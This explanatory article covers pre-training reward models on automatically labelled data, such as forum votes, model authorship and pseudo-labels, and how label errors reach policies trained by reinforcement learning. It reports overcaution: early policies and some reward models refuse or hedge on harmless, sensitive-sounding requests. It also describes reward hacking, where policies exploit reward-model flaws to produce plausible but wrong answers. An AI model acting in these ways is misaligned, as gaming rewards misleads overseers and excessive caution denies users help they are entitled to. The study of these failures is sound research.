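# Pre-training reward models on automatically labelled data, and what later reinforcement learning inherits

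## Reward models, pseudo-labels and the two-stage recipe

A reward model is a model, nearly always an adapted language model, trained to score a response to a prompt or pick the better of two responses. Developers use it in place of human judgement. They collect people's comparisons of responses, train the reward model to predict them, and then use reinforcement learning to adjust another model, the policy, so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and is a common step in turning a raw language model into an assistant.

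Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, while a policy can produce as many responses as the hardware allows. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early assistant from the AI company Anthropic. The main dataset held about 140,000 human comparisons. Reinforcement learning then used some 506,000 prompts, 369,000 of them written by a language model, and the reward model alone scored the answers. The human labels were also noisy. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the company's researchers and its paid raters agreed only about 63% of the time. When a reward model trained on such data scores a bad answer too high, reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards that answer.

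One way to get more from a limited set of human labels is to train the reward model first on a much larger set of automatically labelled examples. How a reward model turns comparisons into scores strongly affects whether this makes the later optimisation safer and cheaper, and what effect errors in the automatic labels have.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives every response a score r and makes the chance that people prefer response A to response B depend only on the gap between the two scores:

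P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the observed labels probable, which means minimising, on average over all preference pairs,

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that people prefer A is about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the label names A and 1.31 if it names B. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap is the probability that the model gave to the opposite outcome, so the label "A" widens the gap with a gradient of 0.27 and the label "B" narrows it with a gradient of 0.73. If the model's ranking is correct, a wrong label in this example therefore has almost three times the gradient of a right one. The loss does not distinguish a mislabelled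 pair from a pair that the model has yet to learn.

The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt changes nothing. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning from one prompt to the next. The overall scale can also drift, and training on weak labels can inflate the gaps into overconfidence. For this reason, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) added a penalty on the squared scores when they trained on noisy labels in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*.

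A more basic worry is that the Bradley-Terry model comes from game matching, while a typical response in a preference dataset is compared with very few others. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue that using the model with so few comparisons needs justification, and they provide convergence results that help justify it. In practice, the formula has fit familiar data reasonably well. Bai and colleagues found that score gaps matched raters' choices closely for a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons, and slightly less closely for one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The match was worse at high scores, which is unfortunate because reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards high scores.

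### Scalar scores and named winners

A discriminative reward model takes a prompt and one response and outputs a single number. It is a language model whose final word-predicting layer has been replaced by a scoring layer, and developers train it with the Bradley-Terry loss. A generative reward model keeps the word-predicting layer. It reads an instruction, the prompt and two responses, then predicts the token "A" if the first response is better or "B" if the second is. Developers train it with the ordinary language-model loss on that one token.

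A generative model needs an extra step to score a single response. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) has the policy's language model write a reference response, then presents the new response and the reference in both orders to offset the model's tendency to favour a position. It averages the two probabilities that the new response wins, giving a score between 0 and 1.

Wang and colleagues also trained discriminative and generative reward models on subsets of 400,000 and 40,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a public collection. The discriminative models did better on 1,000 held-out comparisons from the same collection, but the generative ones did better on 3,000 comparisons from RewardBench, a separate benchmark. They call the result preliminary. Their explanation is that the pairwise loss gives such a strong signal that a capable language model overfits to it. If they are right,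 overfitting matters more than usual when pre-training on automatically labelled data, because that data nearly always comes from somewhere other than the final task.

The difference between the two types is smaller than the architectures suggest. Wang and colleagues trained their generative model with label smoothing, a technique that treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε instead of with certainty. Write Z_A and Z_B for the model's raw outputs for the tokens "A" and "B", and suppose "A" is the correct label. The smoothed loss then works out as

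loss = −log sigmoid(Z_A − Z_B) + ε(Z_A − Z_B)

This is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty for large gaps. With the paper's value of ε = 0.1, widening the gap lowers the loss only until the gap reaches about 2.2, where the predicted probability is 0.9.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adds implicit rewards as a further family. Methods in this family, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the policy directly on preference pairs and define the reward through the policy's own probabilities. They have no separate reward model to pre-train, so the two-stage recipe mostly concerns explicit reward models.

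### Optimising a policy against the scores

Reinforcement learning does not usually chase the score alone. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the policy π, and π_ref is the model that the policy started from. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes it. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) restates the known exact solution, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β).

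Because of that exponential, the same label error can be harmless or ruinous depending on how hard the developer optimises. Suppose the reward model overrates one type of answer by a single point. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy produces that answer at about 7 times the odds it would have without the error. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty rarely exceeded a tenth of a point. They suspected that it might be wholly unnecessary. Presumably the length of training restrained their policies more than the penalty did.

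Two algorithms for optimizing this objective are common in the literature. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limits how much each update can gain from changing the probability of a response, which keeps training stable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes responses with positive results more likely. Subtracting the mean also removes the arbitrary per-prompt constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves in the scores.

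Best-of-n needs no training of the policy at all. The developer draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This too moves the output distribution, and the usual figure for how far is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. For n = 16, the number that Bai and colleagues used most often when collecting data this way, it gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84.

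Researchers long treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same bound in a different way. Beirami and colleagues' counterexample to equality is a model with only two possible outputs, each with probability one half. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The formula is nearly exact when repeats among the n samples are unlikely. If no single response has a probability above one in a million, their bound on the error is below 0.0005 at n = 16. This kind of condition usually holds for long free-text answers but often fails for one-word answers.

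Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n beats the starting model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16, when the same reward decides the winner. A reward model that measured only length could come close to that figure, so a rising score under selection is nearly automatic, and only an outside measure can show whether the responses improved. Best-of-n with an outside measure is a convenient test that takes little compute, but it optimizes the reward only mildly. Reaching a divergence of 10 would take roughly 60,000 samples per prompt, while reinforcement learning can reach it with far fewer.

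### The recipe and where it came from

With the pieces in place, the two-stage reward model and its use come down to three steps:

1. Reward pre-training. The developer takes an ordinary language model and trains it as a reward model on a large set of automatically labelled examples.
2. Task-specific tuning. The developer continues training the same weights on a much smaller set of trusted labels for the intended use.
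3. Policy optimisation. The developer holds the reward model fixed and optimises a policy against it, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n.

The policy does not train directly on the automatic labels. An error in them can affect the policy only if it shapes the reward model's weights and survives the tuning. Tuning can correct such errors, but this depends on the trusted labels covering the cases where they occur. These labels are also trusted only in a relative sense. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data in general as noisy and often based on the verdicts of language models, so some of the labels used for tuning may also be machine-generated.

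The idea builds on two earlier methods, one of which is pseudo-labelling. In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) trained an image classifier on both labelled and unlabelled images, treating the class the network predicted as most probable for each unlabelled image as its true label. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) credits him with first using the method in deep learning for vision. On handwritten digits, it cut the error rate from 8.57% to 5.03% with 600 labelled examples, and from 3.72% to 2.80% with 3,000. Lee gave the predicted labels no weight at the start and raised it gradually, because too much weight on them disturbed learning even from the labelled images.

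The other precursor is preference model pre-training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added a stage between language-model training and tuning on human preferences. Its labels came from public sources such as forum votes and reverted Wikipedia edits. This stage typically used millions of pairs, compared with thousands to tens of thousands for tuning, and it made the tuning more sample-efficient. Bai and colleagues then used the same stage to build their assistant, so the recipe was an early part of reinforcement learning from human feedback at Anthropic.

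### Pseudo-labels and other automatic labels

Lee's method and Askell and colleagues' method both avoid commissioning human judgements, but their labels come from quite different sources. Strictly, a pseudo-label is a model's prediction for an example that no human has judged. A reward model produces pseudo-labels when it ranks new response pairs, and so does a general language model prompted to act as a judge.

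More broadly, automatic labels include any obtained without requesting a judgement. Forum votes count even though they come from people, because those people vote for their own purposes. Fan and colleagues treat the true continuation of a web page as the better response and continuations of other passages as the worse ones. Li and colleagues rank a real image caption above a copy with one fact altered. *WildReward* (2026) extracts 186,000 training examples from users' reactions in ordinary chat logs and uses no preference pairs.

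Pseudo-labels and labels taken from votes or authorship have different errors. A pseudo-label reproduces the labelling model's mistakes, and the model tends to make the same kinds of mistake repeatedly. A label taken from votes or authorship can record them accurately and still be a poor guide to quality. Adding more labels of either type averages out random noise but does not remove errors that follow some feature of the text.

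GRAM, the model of Wang, Gan and colleagues, is a large "foundation" reward model, meaning one built to serve many tasks with little or no further tuning, but it did not learn from pseudo-labels. In its first stage, the model reads a prompt and learns to write two responses to it, with no indication of which is better. This stage is meant to teach it how responses relate to prompts and to each other, and human preference data then teaches it the ranking. Because the first stage uses no preference labels, there are no label errors to inherit, so GRAM's results are not evidence that reward models tolerate bad pseudo-labels. Its successor, described in *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), does use self-training on unlabelled data, and it produces a written rationale along with each preference label.

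### Three meanings of robustness

Claims that pre-training makes a reward model more "robust" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own measurement.

Accuracy on unfamiliar data is the easiest to check. Researchers take comparisons from a source not used in training and count how often the reward model picks the response labelled as better. RewardBench scores measure this kind of accuracy.

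A reward model resists over-optimisation if true quality keeps improving as a policy raises its score. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one and scored it with the other. In one run, the two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples and then diverged. They caution that both reward models might share the same faults. Reward pre-training adds to this concern because two models that start from the same pre-trained weights can inherit the same error, which comparing their scores may not reveal.

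The trained policy is a separate model from the reward model, so testing whether it behaves safely means probing the policy itself. At an earlier stage of the same project, many policies scored very well on harmlessness but answered every remotely sensitive question with exaggerated caution, for instance by urging users to seek professional help at any sign of displeasure. Human testers found it far easier to draw harmful answers out of policies trained for helpfulness alone.

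How well one of these measurements predicts another is partly an open question. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on models that judge responses to images, in which benchmark accuracy and best-of-n accuracy correlated above 0.9 for generative judges. But in their own experiments with scalar reward models, benchmark rank did not predict best-of-n rank, and two reward models trained on separate halves of the same altered captions had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), on models that score each step of a solution, reports that a model could be very useful in practice without locating the wrong steps perfectly. Li and colleagues also retrained a reward model on a policy's own outputs, using automatic checks to supply the labels. Hallucination in the selected captions fell by 5.1 points on a standard measure,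 but the retrained reward model did worse on every reward benchmark they ran.

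## Pre-training on labels read off the data's origin

The easiest automatic labels to collect come with the data. A forum answer has a vote count, a generated answer has a known source, and a message in a chat log usually has a reply from the user. Developers can turn such records into millions of training labels without having a person or a model judge the responses. None of these records was made to measure the quality of a response, and each measures it inaccurately in a different way.

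### Votes on forum answers

Askell and colleagues compared three ways of training a model towards human values: imitating good examples, telling good examples from bad ones, and ranking examples by quality. Ranking did much better than imitation and often gained more from larger models, while telling good from bad did about as well as imitation. For pre-training, however, binary labels apparently worked better than ranked ones, according to the summary of this work in *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which kept the binary form. *WorldPM* also notes that Askell and colleagues had only about 5,000 human preference samples for tuning and tested on data of the same kind. This left open what happens with far more pre-training data, or on unfamiliar tests.

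WorldPM, from Alibaba's Qwen team, pre-trains reward models on preference pairs taken from forums. The prompt is a forum post, and two replies to it form the pair. Each reply's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one if the person who asked the question accepted it. The reply with the higher score is labelled the better one, and the model trains on the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Most posts have a single reply and many replies have no votes, so a large part of any forum yields no pairs. StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, still supplied about 15 million pairs, or some 30 billion tokens. The team trained models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on them, using each pair once.

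They chose StackExchange after a trial in which they trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites: StackExchange, the discussion site Reddit and the question site Quora. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each model agreed with the label; guessing would score 50%. "Arena choices" are people's picks between chatbot answers on the public site Chatbot Arena. "Checkable answers" is the average of five tests, in areas such as mathematics and coding, in which one response is verifiably right. The other three rows are general reward-model benchmarks.

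| Test | StackExchange | StackExchange, mathematics only | Reddit | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena choices | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| Checkable answers | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 |

StackExchange did best on every test, which Wang, Lin and colleagues credit to its stricter quality control. Surprisingly, a model trained only on arguments about mathematics predicted people's choices between chatbots as well as one trained on the whole StackExchange network. The choice of forum therefore mattered much more than the subject. The team concludes that human preferences carry over from one domain to another. The model may instead be learning what a careful answer looks like, which could be much the same whatever the topic.

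A vote measures approval by the readers of one community. This approval tracks correctness fairly well on a site where wrong answers attract downvotes, but other things affect the score too. For example, an early reply has longer to collect votes than a late one, and the score is not adjusted for this.

The team sorted pairs by vote margin, trained on each group separately and concluded that the margin made no real difference, even though a one-vote lead might seem a much noisier label than a lead of eleven. The scores did vary somewhat. On RewardBench, pairs with a margin of one or two votes gave 79.9%, while the three groups with wider margins gave between 84.2% and 85.5%. On RM-Bench the order reversed, with 75.2% for the narrowest margins and 71.1% for the widest. Keeping only the pairs with the widest margins would therefore raise the RewardBench score but lower the RM-Bench score.

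### What improves with more votes

While training on the full 15 million pairs, the team tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on test sets from outside the forum. The results differed so much between kinds of test that an overall average would obscure most of them.

Adversarial tests pair a sound response with a well-written but flawed one, which either contains an inserted factual error or drifts off the question. Loss on all three of these tests fell as a power law for models of every size, meaning that each doubling of the data cut the loss by a roughly constant fraction. Policies exploit a reward model's failure to catch such flaws when they learn to produce answers that look good but are wrong. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that this weakness may come from too little training data. If so, that is a point in favour of reward pre-training, though the flaws in a test set are fixed in advance,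 while a policy in training keeps searching for new ones.

On six further tests with objectively right answers, covering coding, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following, the results depended on model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to generalise to any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on one coding test and on instruction following, but its loss rose on harder material such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. A plausible explanation is that votes reward correct answers, but a model can learn this only if it can recognise which answers are correct, so a small model has to predict the same votes from something else.

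(A rising loss is not quite the same as falling accuracy. The Bradley-Terry loss punishes confident mistakes heavily, so a model can rank as many pairs correctly as before and still have a higher loss if its score gaps have grown.)

At about 12.6 million pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model's training loss dropped suddenly while its gradients spiked. The team calls this a moment of epiphany and takes it as a sign that the model had found a more general representation of preference. That may be right, but one jump in one training curve is weak evidence.

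More data did not improve results on subjective tests, in which the label is an opinion. The labels came from crowd choices in Chatbot Arena, expert ratings in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and verdicts by GPT-4. Loss levelled off early or rose at every model size, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

Their main suspect was style. They measured four features of each response (its length and its numbers of lists, headers and bold passages) and fitted a combined score

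R = α · (difference in reward) + β · (difference in style)

to the test labels. If an evaluator likes long answers, the style term absorbs that taste, and what remains is a fairer test of the reward model's view of the content. With this correction, the 72-billion model beat the 7-billion model, except on GPT-4's verdicts, where it stayed slightly behind. The correction hardly changed results on the expert ratings, which suggests that careful annotation had already kept style out of them. But more training pairs still brought no improvement, and the team leaves the reason open.

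This gap is awkward for the two-stage recipe because developers have less need of a reward model where a program can check the answer. Wang, Lin and colleagues say that rule-based rewards now cover much of mathematics and coding, and that reward models remain indispensable mainly in subjective areas. In those areas, more votes did not directly help the pre-trained model, although tuning it afterwards improved its results on some subjective tests.

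The safety results were also mixed. The models got better at recognising genuinely harmful content, then levelled off. On harmless requests that only sound dangerous, loss rose late in training because the models had become more conservative. The team attributes this to the possibility that an innocent question, such as one about weapons in a video game, might draw out knowledge that transfers to real weapons. That may be right, but the pattern also resembles the exaggerated caution that Bai and colleagues saw in their early policies, which a reward model with this leaning would presumably encourage.

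### Length as a shortcut

StackExchange replies with more votes tend to be somewhat longer, so the model can use length as a clue from the first batch of training. To see how far it relied on length, the team split held-out forum pairs by whether the longer or shorter reply had won. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where the longer reply had won and 57% of pairs where the shorter one had.

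A model that went by length alone would have scored 100% where the longer reply had won and 0% where the shorter reply had won, so even at this stage the model was using other evidence, though the 25-point gap was large. It had learned almost at once that the longer reply usually won. As training continued, accuracy where the longer reply had won stayed about the same, while accuracy where the shorter reply had won rose by roughly the same number of points with each doubling of the data.

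The team also measured how length correlated with the labels and with the model's predictions. Both correlations were positive, but the model's was stronger and tended to fall as data and model size grew. The model exaggerated a pattern that was really in the votes, and more data reduced the exaggeration. More votes from the same forum cannot remove the pattern itself, because a model that predicted every vote perfectly would favour longer replies exactly as often as the voters do. It is less clear whether anyone should want to remove it, since a longer reply often reflects more effort and may be better.

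When selecting from 256 responses by a 7-billion-parameter assistant, the reward models also chose shorter answers on average as their training progressed, and the 72-billion-parameter reward model chose shorter ones than the 7-billion-parameter one. Whether this improved benchmark scores depended on the judge. On Arena Hard, where the judging model is instructed to value concise answers, the 72-billion model improved up to about 10 million training pairs. AlpacaEval's judge is instructed only to pick the best output from a human perspective, and its scores correlate strongly with length unless corrected for it. The 72-billion model's AlpacaEval score peaked at 0.6 million pairs, 4% of the training data.

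Even tests with checkable answers can have this problem. In one coding test, the length and correctness of Claude 3 Haiku's responses had a correlation of about −0.6, meaning that shorter programs were more often correct. The team dropped those responses because a reward model could have scored well on them just by rating shorter programs higher.

### Which model wrote the response

When a language model generates a response, the developer knows which model it was and roughly how capable that model is. *CodePMP* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this knowledge to label responses. A language model describes what each piece of public source code from GitHub does, and the description becomes the prompt. Two DeepSeek coding models, one with 6.7 billion parameters and the other with 1.3 billion, then write code to match it. The larger model's code is always labelled as the better response. The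 full dataset covers 28 million files and 19 billion tokens.

The loss has two parts:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(stronger) − r(weaker)) − Σ log P(next token of the stronger model's code)

Pre-training uses the Bradley-Terry loss and the ordinary language-modelling loss. The language-modelling loss trains the model to write the preferred code as well as score it, and is meant to stop the ranking task from eroding the model's general abilities.

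Nobody runs the code to see whether it works, so the label reflects a difference in average ability between two models and can be wrong for any single prompt. Errors are probably most common on easy prompts, where both models write a working program and the choice between them is close to arbitrary. The paper does not estimate how often the labels are wrong, but it proposes using execution results to make more accurate pairs in future.

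Length is a smaller worry here than with forum votes. The preferred responses average 194.5 tokens and the rejected ones 189.9, and Yu and colleagues conclude from this that length does not bias the training. Similar averages do not guarantee that, but they make "longer is better" a poor rule for predicting the labels. Other signs of which model wrote a response remain, such as naming and commenting habits. A reward model could fit the labels very well by learning to recognise the small model's habits, without learning much about correct code. Using two models from one family should limit this risk, since their habits are likely to be similar.

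The team tried other ways of building pairs, including some with the original GitHub code as the preferred response and some in which the weaker model saw a description with 10% removed. Pairing the larger model's output with the smaller model's worked best on every test set. A little surprisingly, human-written code worked less well as the preferred response than the output of a fairly small model. One possible reason is that human code is too easy to tell from generated code, so the reward model learns less from ranking the two.

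Pre-training on GitHub code also did better than pre-training on pairs from StackExchange and Reddit when the tuned reward models had to pick out correct mathematics solutions, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. Forum conversation may have little to offer mathematical reasoning, so this result is weak evidence about general helpfulness. The paper also reports no sign of diminishing returns from adding pairs, but its plot increases the data by a factor of about 1.4 at each step. Even with a steady gain per step, each further point of accuracy therefore takes more additional pairs than the last.

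### Same policy or different policy

CodePMP still assumes that one author is better than the other. POLAR, a method from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, drops this assumption. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to recognise whether two responses came from the same policy.

The argument for doing this starts from the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective, written out in full:

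π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when those responses are compared, leaving only the ratio of two policies. On this view, a reward function describes how the target policy differs from the starting one. It is high for responses that the target policy would give more often than the starting policy would. The average of the first term over the target policy's responses equals β times the KL divergence between the two policies, which is zero when they are identical.

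Dou and colleagues infer that a reward model could learn to measure differences between policies in general, before anyone has decided which policy is desirable. Their reward model reads a prompt, a reference response and a candidate response, and gives one number. For each training example, they pick two policies at random. Policy A writes two responses, a₁ and a₂, and policy B writes one, b. The loss is

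loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b))

so the model learns to give a candidate a higher score if it shares an author with the reference.

The first formula motivates this loss but does not imply it. The reward in the formula depends on one response, while the trained model compares two. A property of the Bradley-Terry loss closes most of the gap. With unlimited data and a large pool of policies, the loss is lowest when, up to a constant,

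r(x, a₁, y) = log [ P(y if the author of a₁ wrote it) / P(y if another policy in the pool wrote it) ]

This is again a log ratio of policies, but the rest of the pool replaces the starting policy. The score therefore estimates how much more likely a response is to come from the model that wrote the reference than from another model in the pool.

POLAR's pre-training objective does not measure quality. Given a reference from a poor model, the pre-trained POLAR would prefer responses typical of that model. Quality is introduced in the tuning stage, where people rank three responses to a prompt. The best one becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. Reinforcement learning then also needs a reference response for every prompt. The paper lists this requirement, which forum-trained reward models do not have, as a limitation.

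The labels always identify the right author, because the developers generated the data themselves, but they can be uninformative. The pool contains 53 chat models and 131 base models, which are trained only to continue text, and 78 of the base models are checkpoints from a single training run. Two neighbouring checkpoints may write almost identically, yet the loss still treats them as different authors. The team also found that low sampling temperatures, which make a model's outputs more predictable, gave too little contrast for learning, and that at high temperatures the outputs no longer characterised the policy properly. Some models fell into repetitive loops, which the team shortened but deliberately did not remove entirely, because they are part of how those models write.

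The dataset contains 3.6 trillion tokens, about 120 times as many as WorldPM's. About 99% of it is text that base models generated by continuing ordinary passages, and only about 1% comes from chat models responding to instructions. The method saves on human labels, but according to the paper, sampling all this text costs considerably more than preparing ordinary language-model data.

To see how the method scales, the team trained five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens. Loss on held-out examples followed

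L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425)

where N is the number of parameters. The fit is close, with an R² of 0.9886. A similar law holds for training compute C, L = 2.4 · C^(−0.0342), with an R² of 0.9912. These exponents are small. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 3%, and ten times as many cut it by about 9%. If N counts single parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 0.42 at 50 million and 0.37 at 1 billion, where guessing would give 0.69.

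The released models have 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters, both outside the range of the fit. The law also cannot hold forever, because it predicts that the loss shrinks towards zero, yet two models will sometimes give the same short answer, and no reward model can then tell which of them wrote it. The predictable improvement is in recognising authors, and only experiments can show how that skill relates to usefulness as a reward. After tuning, the two released models predicted human preferences about equally well, but the larger one worked better for reinforcement learning.

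### Users' reactions in real conversations

The labels in *WildReward*, the model trained on chat logs, come from what users did after reading a response. Chat logs are closer to an assistant's actual work than forum threads or generated programs are, but they normally contain only one response to each message, so there is no pair for the Bradley-Terry loss to compare.

Single responses call for a different kind of loss. A common choice for graded labels is ordinal regression. Suppose that reactions fall into ordered grades from clear displeasure to clear satisfaction. The model gives each response a score r, and the chance of a grade above level k is

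P(grade > k) = sigmoid(r − c_k)

where the thresholds c_k are the same for all prompts. Fixed thresholds give the score a meaning that carries over from one prompt to another, unlike a Bradley-Terry score.

A reaction measures whether the user was satisfied and showed it. Many people who get a good answer just leave, so the examples over-represent users who had something to say. More seriously, users can react only to what they notice. Someone who misses a false claim may thank the assistant for it, and someone who gets a justified refusal may complain. These errors depend on the content of the response and would tend to favour agreeable, confident answers, which is worrying because a policy will later try to maximise the reward. The size of the effect is hard to estimate without independent checks of the answers.

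### A first stage with no labels

It would be natural to credit any improvement from these methods to their labels. GRAM is a good reason to be careful about that. Its first stage, in which the model learns to write two responses to a prompt x, uses the loss

loss = −log π(y_a, y_b | x)

The order of the responses carries no information, so the developers can swap them to get more varied examples. Wang, Gan and colleagues used 400,000 pairs from a collection with preference labels, and ignored the labels to simulate unlabelled data.

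The first stage helped even though its unlabelled pairs could not teach the model which response was better. At 8 billion parameters, GRAM averaged 85.1% on RewardBench, compared with 80.7% for a generative reward model trained with label smoothing but without the first stage. At 3 billion parameters, the figures were 83.6% and 79.0%. The benefit also depended on the text used in the first stage. After tuning on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, a reward model with no first stage reached 56.5% accuracy, one first trained on general data with all summarisation removed reached 67.4%, and one first trained on summaries reached 74.7%.

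CodePMP's experiments also suggest that ranking labels help, but much less on their own than one might expect. Yu and colleagues compared pre-training with the ranking loss alone, the language-modelling loss alone, and both. The language-modelling version was trained without comparisons, only to write the stronger model's code. After tuning, each reward model had to choose among 32 to 256 candidate solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics. The language-modelling version beat the ranking-only version in three of the four settings, scoring 37.6% against 34.4% with 32 candidates, for example. Using both losses gave 41.8% with 32 candidates, and beat the better single loss by about 4 to 7 points across the four settings.

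Forum votes and authorship labels can still be useful. In the forum trial, the WorldPM models scored up to 84.4% on RewardBench before any tuning on the target task. Exposure to the text cannot explain that score, because a newly added scoring layer needs labels to establish which direction means "better". It is harder to tell how much of the improvement that remains after tuning comes from the votes, and how much from training on the text of millions of questions and answers. A direct test would run the first stage twice on the same text, once with the real labels and once with the labels shuffled or left out, and then tune both models on the same human judgements.

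## Pre-training on labels predicted by a model

Votes and authorship records exist only for some kinds of text, but a reward model can rank any two responses that a policy can generate, and that ranking can serve as a pseudo-label. A pseudo-label contains only what the labelling model could already infer, so it is unclear what that model could learn by training on its own labels.

### Why a model cannot learn from its own probabilities

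Let d be the gap between the scores of responses A and B, so that the model's probability for A is sigmoid(d). Suppose the training target is a probability q instead of a definite winner. The Bradley-Terry loss becomes

loss = −q · log sigmoid(d) − (1 − q) · log(1 − sigmoid(d))

and its gradient with respect to the gap is

sigmoid(d) − q

Naive self-training sets q to the model's own prediction, sigmoid(d). The gradient is then zero for every pair, so adding more pairs never changes the weights. Drawing each label at random with the predicted probability does not help. A model that gives A a probability of 0.73 would receive the label "A" 73% of the time, with a gradient of −0.27, and "B" 27% of the time, with a gradient of 0.73. The expected gradient is still zero, so the labels add only noise. A fresh model trained on the same targets would get nonzero gradients, but its loss is lowest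 when it reproduces the old model's predictions.

Developers therefore need another source of improvement. They can keep only some of the predictions, round each one to a definite winner (a hard label), use more computation for labelling than for an ordinary prediction, or label with a different model. Most methods combine several of these.

Hard labels on their own do change the model. Rounding 0.73 up to 1 gives a gradient of −0.27, which widens the gap between the two responses' rewards. Whether the gap should widen depends on the model's calibration, or how closely its probabilities match how often it is right. If the responses it rates at 0.73 win 73% of the time, human labels would leave the gap unchanged on average, and hard pseudo-labels make the model overconfident. If those responses win 90% of the time, human labels would also widen the gap.

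Widening the gap between two responses' scores never changes which one the model ranks higher. It can improve the ranking only on other pairs, through the weights that all pairs share. For example, a reward model might confidently prefer mathematics answers that end in the right number. If those answers also tend to show their working, training on the confident pairs raises the score for showing working, which can decide the ranking of a pair where the model could not check the number. Errors spread in the same way. If the winners of the confident pairs are mostly long, the model learns to favour length where it was previously unsure.

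### Keeping only the confident predictions

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, combine selection with hard labels. Their method, SSRM, has five steps:

1. Train a generative reward model on a small set of labelled pairs.
2. Use it to pick the better response in each unlabelled pair.
3. Keep the pairs where its choice has a probability of at least 0.8, and add them to the labelled ones with that choice as a hard label.
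4. Train a reward model on the combined set, for one pass.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new model, for three rounds in total.

He and colleagues write that keeping every pseudo-label would make the final model perform exactly like the first. That is true when the labels are probabilities, but hard labels would change the weights even without a filter. In their experiments, they start each round from the original language model because they expected repeated passes over the data to cause overfitting. The new model therefore has to learn the labels from scratch instead of becoming more confident in them.

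The main experiment used 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets, with most of the labels hidden. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model started with the true labels for one sixteenth of the pairs.

| Training data for Llama 3 8B | Pairs | Share pseudo-labelled | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sixteenth of the true labels | 43,750 | 0% | 68.8 |
| SSRM, round 1 | 95,150 | 54% | 79.0 |
| SSRM, round 2 | 290,750 | 85% | 82.8 |
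| SSRM, round 3 | 351,750 | 88% | 84.2 |
| One quarter of the true labels | 175,000 | 0% | 83.7 |
| All the true labels | 700,000 | 0% | 86.2 |

He and colleagues conclude that SSRM comes close to training on an equal volume of labelled data. The pools of responses were equal, but SSRM's last round used about half as many training pairs as the fully labelled run, which makes its score more impressive. The result for a quarter of the true labels is less favourable to SSRM. About 131,000 extra true labels improved the model nearly as much as 308,000 pseudo-labels, so a pseudo-label was worth a little under half a true one. Pseudo-labels are still worth using if they cost almost nothing to produce.

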